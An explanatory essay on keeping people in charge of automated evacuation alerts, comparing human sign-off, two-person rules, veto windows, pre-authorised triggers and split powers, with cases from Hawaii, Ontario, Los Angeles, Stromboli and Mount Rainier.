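An official can decide when to evacuate as well as software can, but only if she is awake and understands the situation in time. If she approves a map she can't check, she has decided very little. Any arrangement that keeps people in charge therefore has to deal with officials who are asleep and officials who can't check what they are approving.

### What real authority requires

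A person has real authority over an evacuation order if five things are true:

1. She can refuse, and the order then stays unsent.
2. She has time to judge before the order goes out or comes too late.
3. She has some information that does not come from the software.
4. She can see the exact text and the exact area that the system will use.
5. She has to answer for the result.

In January 2025, Los Angeles County staff could refuse to send a warning and were accountable for it afterwards, but they mistakenly warned ten million people because their screen did not show the area the system would use. In July 2025, the officials in charge of Kerr County had all the authority they needed but were asleep.

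Independent information is the hardest of these to arrange quickly. At Mount Rainier, engineers have added low-frequency sound sensors and webcams to the ground sensors. The combination helps scientists tell a mudflow from an earthquake or an eruption, according to the Seismological Society of America. But the webcams update only once an hour, according to EarthScope, so a mudflow could reach the nearest towns before the next picture. A duty officer would do better to check whether a different kind of sensor further down the valley has also detected the flow.

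Officials who approve a trigger months ahead can also meet most of these conditions, though they can't know what else will be happening when the trigger is met.

### Human sign-off

Requiring a person to approve each evacuation order gives that person a clear power to refuse. How the office is run and what the software displays determine whether the approver has enough time, enough information and an accurate preview of the order. If nobody answers an approval request at 3 a.m., no order goes out, no matter how strong the evidence is.

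Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-Constrained Agentic AI*, propose making sign-off a technical condition of every public wildfire alert. In their design, software combines readings from drones, ground sensors and satellites into a confidence score. If the score is high enough, it sends drones for a second look, and if the score then passes a higher threshold, it asks a person to review the case. The rule for the public alert is:

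alert goes out ⇔ confidence is above the threshold AND a person has approved

The approval is a digital signature. Several agencies jointly run a blockchain, a shared record that no single agency can alter, and a program on it checks the signature before releasing the alert. A careless programmer or an intruder in the detection software therefore could not skip the approval. In the simulated version, seven computers check each entry, and the system still works if up to two of them fail or send false data.

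Akarma and colleagues tested the design on a simulated landscape of 100 by 100 cells, in 20 runs of about eight hours each. They tried to confuse the software by adding heat sources that were not fires. The false alert rate was 22% for software acting alone and 6% for the full design. Some of this improvement came from the second look, which the software-only version also lacked. But removing only the human review more than tripled the false alerts, so the review seems to account for most of the improvement.

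The simulated reviewer takes 30 seconds on average and always answers. A real reviewer might not answer, and under the rule the alert would then never be sent. The simulation measured false alerts and delays, so it shows the main benefit of sign-off. It did not measure the main drawback, which is that real fires can go unannounced because nobody approved the alert.

Human approval and the blockchain add little delay. Akarma and colleagues report that together they add less than 5% in one comparison and at most 8% in another, but both figures are relative to the time it takes to detect the fire. Human review accounts for 28% of the whole delay before an alert, and the blockchain for 12%. If the review takes 30 seconds, the whole delay is about 107 seconds and the two checks take about 43 of them, which hardly matters when a fire is two hours from a town.

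Akarma and colleagues suggest guarding against a reviewer's bad judgement by requiring several signatures or a delay for a second review. Either would make it more likely that an alert fails to go out at night.

### Two signatures

After Hawaii's false missile alert, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would recommend that more than one authorised person check any alert affecting a large share of the population before it is sent. Hawaii's two-person rule covers tests as well as real alerts, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

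A second person could have caught the error behind Ontario's false nuclear alert of January 2020. At each shift change, the duty officer was supposed to log in to the live alerting system, log out, and then send a practice alert on the training system. That morning the officer, believing they had switched to the training system, chose a ready-made message about the Pickering nuclear plant and sent it to the public. The Government of Ontario's investigation found that both systems could be open at once and used identical messages, with nothing in the training version to mark it as an exercise. Staff had a common understanding about who should approve an alert, but the system didn't require that approval, so one user could draft and send an alert alone.

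A second employee was on the same shift. If the system had required that colleague's approval, the colleague could have caught the error by asking which emergency the alert was about.

Requiring a second person to sign off gives less protection against bad advice from software, as Skitka's study of pairs of students showed. It helps more if that person has evidence that doesn't come from the software, such as a fire captain who can see the flames.

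Requiring a second official's approval also makes it more likely that an evacuation order will not go out. Suppose each official answers in time 90% of the time. With one approver, 10% of orders fail to go out. If two particular officials must both approve, 19% fail. If any two of five officials can approve, fewer than one order in 2,000 fails. That last figure assumes that the five miss calls independently, but a power cut could disable all their phones at once.

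### Veto windows

Designers of building fire alarms face the same choice on a smaller scale. Nearly all alarms sound within 10 seconds of detecting a fire, without anyone's approval. *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* (Rietz, 2017) describes two exceptions in the American fire alarm code, both of which require the local authority's permission.

One way to keep people in charge is to send the alarm first to a control room that is always staffed, where someone decides whether to sound it in the rest of the building. The code sets no time limit for this decision, and authorities rarely allow the arrangement.

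The other way to keep people in charge is a veto window. When a detector goes off, staff have 15 seconds to acknowledge it. If they do, they get 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. The alarm sounds if staff miss either deadline, or as soon as a second detector goes off. A theatre can switch the delay on during a performance with stage smoke, when trained staff are watching, and off when the building is empty.

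An evacuation order could work the same way. If nobody answers at 3 a.m., the order goes out automatically when the window ends, so the window's length matters most on nights when nobody is there to end it early.

In a hypothetical valley of 400 people, sensors detect a mudflow 12 minutes before it will reach them, and the slowest residents need 8 minutes to get to high ground. The person deciding whether to evacuate therefore has at most 12 − 8 = 4 minutes if everyone is to have time to escape.

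| Veto window | Time left when the order goes out unanswered | Result for the slowest residents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10 minutes | Safe, with 2 minutes to spare |
| 4 minutes | 8 minutes | Reach high ground just as the flow arrives |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 6 minutes too late |

If the order waited for the full 10-minute window, only people within two minutes of high ground would escape. The window would do no harm if an alert officer saw the danger in the first minute and released the order early, but people would die if she were asleep or kept looking for more evidence.

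Even the 4-minute limit is optimistic. If sending the message takes a minute, the limit falls to 3 minutes. If the flow also moves 20% faster than forecast, it arrives after 10 minutes and the limit falls to 1 minute, so the 2-minute window would be too long. Rainier's original equipment needed four minutes or more to report a flow, which would have used up the entire 4-minute limit before anyone saw the alert.

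The acknowledgement rule from fire alarms would help here. The officer would have to press a key within 30 seconds to get the rest of the time to decide. If nobody pressed it, the order would go out at once and residents would have 11.5 minutes to evacuate. An officer who is there could use the remaining time to compare sensor readings and check whether engineers are working on one of the sensors, but she wouldn't have time to phone someone up the valley.

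The rule about a second detector is riskier to copy because it assumes that detectors fail independently. Three of the five stations behind the false Nevada earthquake report shared one communications fault.

A veto window would also probably lead officials who fear false alarms to let more orders through than they would under sign-off, including more wrong ones. Under sign-off, an official who fears a public row can keep an order from going out by doing nothing. Under a veto, she has to act to stop it, and if people then die, it will be clear who stopped it.

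### Triggers that officials approve in advance

American nuclear plants have the most developed system of pre-authorised triggers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls them emergency action levels and defines them as "pre-determined, site-specific, observable triggers". A trigger might be a certain pressure in the building around the reactor. When a plant reaches one of these levels, it enters one of four emergency classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency".

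The company that runs the plant has to agree on the first set of levels with state and local governments, and the NRC has to approve them. The company then reviews the levels with those governments every year. Once the instruments show that the plant has passed a level, staff have 15 minutes to declare an emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Those authorities should then be able to complete most of the first public alert within about 15 minutes. Under NRC rules, staff may not treat the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the fault to avoid the declaration.

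None of this orders anyone to leave. NRC's *Protective Action Recommendations* explains that in a general emergency, plant staff recommend protective measures and state or local officials make the final decision. Government also remains responsible for sounding the public alarm. The trigger removes discretion only over whether to tell officials, which is a smaller power than an automatic order but still useful. In Kerr County in 2025, nobody had a comparable duty to keep trying until an official answered.

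The control room is staffed at 3 a.m., and the plant's communication plan must name alternates for the people in charge at both ends of the communication link. An official still has to answer the call and decide. The process can take 45 minutes if everyone uses the full time allowed, which would be far too slow for a mudflow. The rules are based on the assumption that officials will usually have substantial time to make a judgement.

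Nuclear rules also require companies to keep their evacuation estimates up to date. They must estimate how long an evacuation would take, and check the local population every year. If growth adds 25% or 30 minutes to the longest evacuation time, whichever is less, they must redo the analysis. A town that chose the river level for ordering an evacuation ten years ago may not have to review it, even if developers have since built 500 houses beside its only road.

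Stromboli, a volcanic island off Sicily, goes further and warns the public automatically. About 500 people live there, and thousands more visit in summer. A tsunami from a landslide on the volcano would reach the coast in less than about four minutes, according to a presentation on OceanExpert. The Department of Civil Protection's *What to know* (2022) describes two experimental systems that sound sirens automatically, one for tsunamis and one for the largest explosions. Both add a spoken message in Italian and English.

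The tsunami system set off a warning on 4 December 2022. *Stromboli Dec 4 2022 tsunami yes or no* (2022), from Italy's volcano institute, INGV, reports that the wave was real but small and did no damage. Anyone who ran uphill did not need to, but a person who waited to see how high the water would rise would have had no time left to warn them.

An automatic trigger that works without an official can still fail in the middle of the night. INGV's *Stromboli deactivates the tsunami early warning system* reports that a technical problem had stopped the detectors, and that engineers hoped to visit within days. During such an outage, the island needs people to watch the sea and a way for them to sound the sirens by hand.

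### Splitting the powers

Stromboli also divides authority by the size of the response. The sirens sound automatically, but people decide on wider measures. The Sicilian regional government decides when to raise the state of readiness for events it can handle. For events that need national help, the national Department of Civil Protection decides in agreement with the region.

One way to split powers is to let software warn the public but allow only a person to order an evacuation. If no official answers at 3 a.m., people still get a warning, and those who heed it can leave. But no official closes the area, sends buses or opens shelters, and residents who leave only when ordered will stay at home. This works better for dangers that people can escape on foot than for those that require buses and ambulances.

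Another way to divide authority is to let software widen a warning but never shrink it or give the all-clear. Using the earlier figures, mistakenly adding a second town like the riverside one would cause 0.1 expected deaths, while telling its residents to go home just before the fire arrived could kill 20 people. The software should therefore need much stronger evidence to lift a warning than to extend one, and a person might as well check that evidence, since lifting a warning is usually less urgent.

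The figures are different for the care home, where moving the residents by mistake would be expected to cause five deaths. Software that extends a warning to cover a care home should therefore alert the staff and call for transport, but a person should decide whether to move the residents.

Under this rule, if nobody answers at 3 a.m., evacuees stay out longer than they need to. Most of them would have a bad night, but the delay could be dangerous for frail people sitting in cold cars. The rule also prolongs false alarms, because a person has to withdraw the warning even after the software detects its own mistake.

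Turning off a siren after a false alarm is a poor substitute for announcing an all-clear. In May 2023 an old mudflow siren in Puyallup, near Mount Rainier, went off because of a mechanical fault. Police quickly turned it off, and the authorities announced that there was no mudflow. In a real mudflow, the county's sirens would sound until their batteries died or the mud destroyed them, according to News From The States' *‘There is NO lahar’* (2023). A resident who hears a siren stop therefore can't tell whether the alarm was false or the mudflow has reached the siren.

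### The designs on four hazards

The table compares the designs by the time each hazard allows.

| Hazard | Time available | Sign-off by one or two people | Veto window | Pre-authorised trigger | Split powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | Seconds | Too slow | Too slow | Works for a warning | Software warns; no order to give |
| Mudflow, first town | 10 to 15 minutes | Only with staff at the desk | A few minutes at most | Works if detection is reliable | Software sounds sirens; people handle roads and towns downstream |
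| Wind-driven fire | One to three hours | Works if someone answers | Often affordable | Works for a line on a map | Software warns at once; people order |
| Hurricane | Days | Works well | Little use | Can force officials to decide | People order |

For an earthquake, the people in charge are those who set the threshold beforehand and can switch off bad stations afterwards.

The right warning system for a mudflow depends on how far down the valley a community is. The nearest small towns may have even less time than the table gives them, since *The Mount Rainier Lahar Detection System* puts it at 5 to 10 minutes. If people need 8 minutes and have 5, even an instant warning will not save those furthest from high ground. The larger communities have about an hour. Software could reasonably sound the sirens in the nearest towns by itself while a duty officer decides about the rest. By then she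 would already have some evidence from people in the towns where the sirens had sounded.

At Rainier, staff at two round-the-clock centres currently start the warning. This mostly solves the problem of getting human sign-off at 3 a.m., because both centres receive the detection and one may act if the other is slow. Sign-off would still delay the warning by a minute or two, which the nearest towns may not have.

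In a wind-driven fire, a veto window can be long enough for a person to call a crew and still fit within the time available. The riverside town had 37 minutes to spare, so an order sent after a 15-minute window would still go out 22 minutes before the deadline. But if the fire speeds up during those 15 minutes, the road may no longer be safe, and an order to drive out could kill people who would have survived indoors. The software would have to repeat its calculation when the window closes. If leaving has become too dangerous, it would have to withhold the order or switch to a shelter-in-place order that officials have approved in advance.

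A county that doesn't trust software to order a fire evacuation could use the approach used for nuclear emergencies. When the fire crossed an agreed line, the software would send an evacuation warning and call the officials on a list until one of them decided whether to order an evacuation.

When a hurricane is still days away, officials have time to decide whether to order an evacuation. An automatic order would save a few hours, but it matters more that a person weighs the hospitals, roads and tides. Officials can still fail to act when they have time. Yancey County had almost a day's notice before Hurricane Helene and sent no alert. An automatic trigger could address this without ordering an evacuation, by passing the decision to the state if the county hasn't recorded one, for or against, by a set time before the expected flood.

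### What any design needs around it

Every design here works better if someone is on duty at all hours. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so a county needs at least five to allow for holidays and illness. Kerr County's emergency office lists one employee. Small counties can share a desk or, as at Rainier, give the job to a 911 centre that is already open. The staff also need to have no other duties that would delay them. NRC rules require nuclear companies to show this for people with emergency tasks, but it was not true of Kerr County's two dispatchers.

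The preview should show the final message as it will leave the system, with its area drawn on a map and the number of people it will reach. In 2026 the FCC proposed that broadcasters reject any internet-based alert without a valid digital signature. Currently they must reject an alert with an invalid signature but may broadcast one that has none. FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026) also quotes Washington State's emergency agency, which wants safeguards to ensure that the public receives exactly what the sender sent. A signature helps by revealing any change made after signing, but it would not have helped if the Los Angeles software had lost the target area before the message was signed, so the approver still needs to see the final message.

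Cancelling a mistaken alert has to be much faster than it was in Ontario. The duty officer there recognised the mistake immediately and called a supervisor at 7:25 a.m., two minutes after the alert. Nobody had prepared a message for withdrawing an alert, and most supervisors lacked either access to the alert system or training in it. An employee of the company that runs the system advised against using it for the correction. At 8:15 a senior official said the text needed their approval, which they gave at 8:43. The correction went out at 9:11.

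Hawaii's emergency management agency announced its error on social media 13 minutes after sending a false alert, but its correction reached phones much later, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The agency has since prepared messages for withdrawing a false alert. It makes sense to require two people to send an alert but only one to withdraw one she knows is a mistake.

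Phones can also show an alert again after it has been cancelled. The FCC found that one mobile carrier gives the same alert a different number on each generation of its network, so a phone that moves between generations may repeat the alert. The FCC thinks this may have caused some of the repeated alerts during the Los Angeles fires, and proposes using a single number for each alert on all networks.

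Drills are necessary but can set off false alerts, as they did in Hawaii and Ontario. Hawaii now has a supervisor oversee them, and the FCC recommends a closed test system. The public needs practice as well. More than 20 schools near Mount Rainier take part in a mudflow drill that Terbush, in *A focus on lahars in Pierce County*, calls the largest volcano exercise in the world. Some walk the whole route to high ground, while another 30,000 students above the valley floor practise staying inside to keep the roads clear, according to the Washington Military Department's *Volcano drill proves survival absolutely possible*. Timing those walks would show whether 8 minutes is enough, and therefore how long a veto window can be.

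Staff should sometimes run an evacuation with the software switched off. Kates and Martuscello's *Keeping humans in the loop* argues that emergency managers must remain able to do the work by hand, partly because many AI tools depend on a network connection. Equipment also needs upkeep, but Rainier's original detection system had no dedicated maintenance budget, according to USGS's *Rainier Lahar Detection System* (2023).

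Logs are useful only if somebody reads them before a disaster. Investigators in Ontario read them after the false alert and found that duty officers had often skipped the practice alert at shift change. An agency should also review its near misses, including every order that a person stopped. If the flood came in 6 of 20 such cases, for example, the review would show that officials are blocking too many good orders.

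### Whether the person is there to take the blame

Some people will object that an officer with two minutes to judge a machine's order is there only to take the blame, and in some designs this is true. If she can't see the target area, has only the software's map as evidence, and would face an inquiry for stopping the order, she must answer for the result but lacks the other four parts of authority.

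Giving the officer a smaller question helps. Two minutes is too little time to decide whether 400 people should leave their homes, but it may be enough for her to tell whether two different sensors show the same mudflow. Officials can settle the larger question beforehand and sign their decision. Similarly, nuclear operators have 15 minutes to judge whether the plant has passed an agreed level, but don't have to decide how much radiation justifies evacuating a town.

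The county should then write down who is responsible for what. The officer would be responsible for comparing the sensor readings, the officials for the threshold and the length of the window, and the vendor for sending the message to the right place. A court or an angry public might not accept this division, but the officer would have a written record to cite.

Drills can show whether two minutes is enough time for officers to recognize and stop a false alarm. If they stop 12 of 20 planted false alarms and let the real ones through, the two-minute window is worth having. If they stop none, the county should remove the window, tell residents that the siren is automatic, and name the officials who approved it.
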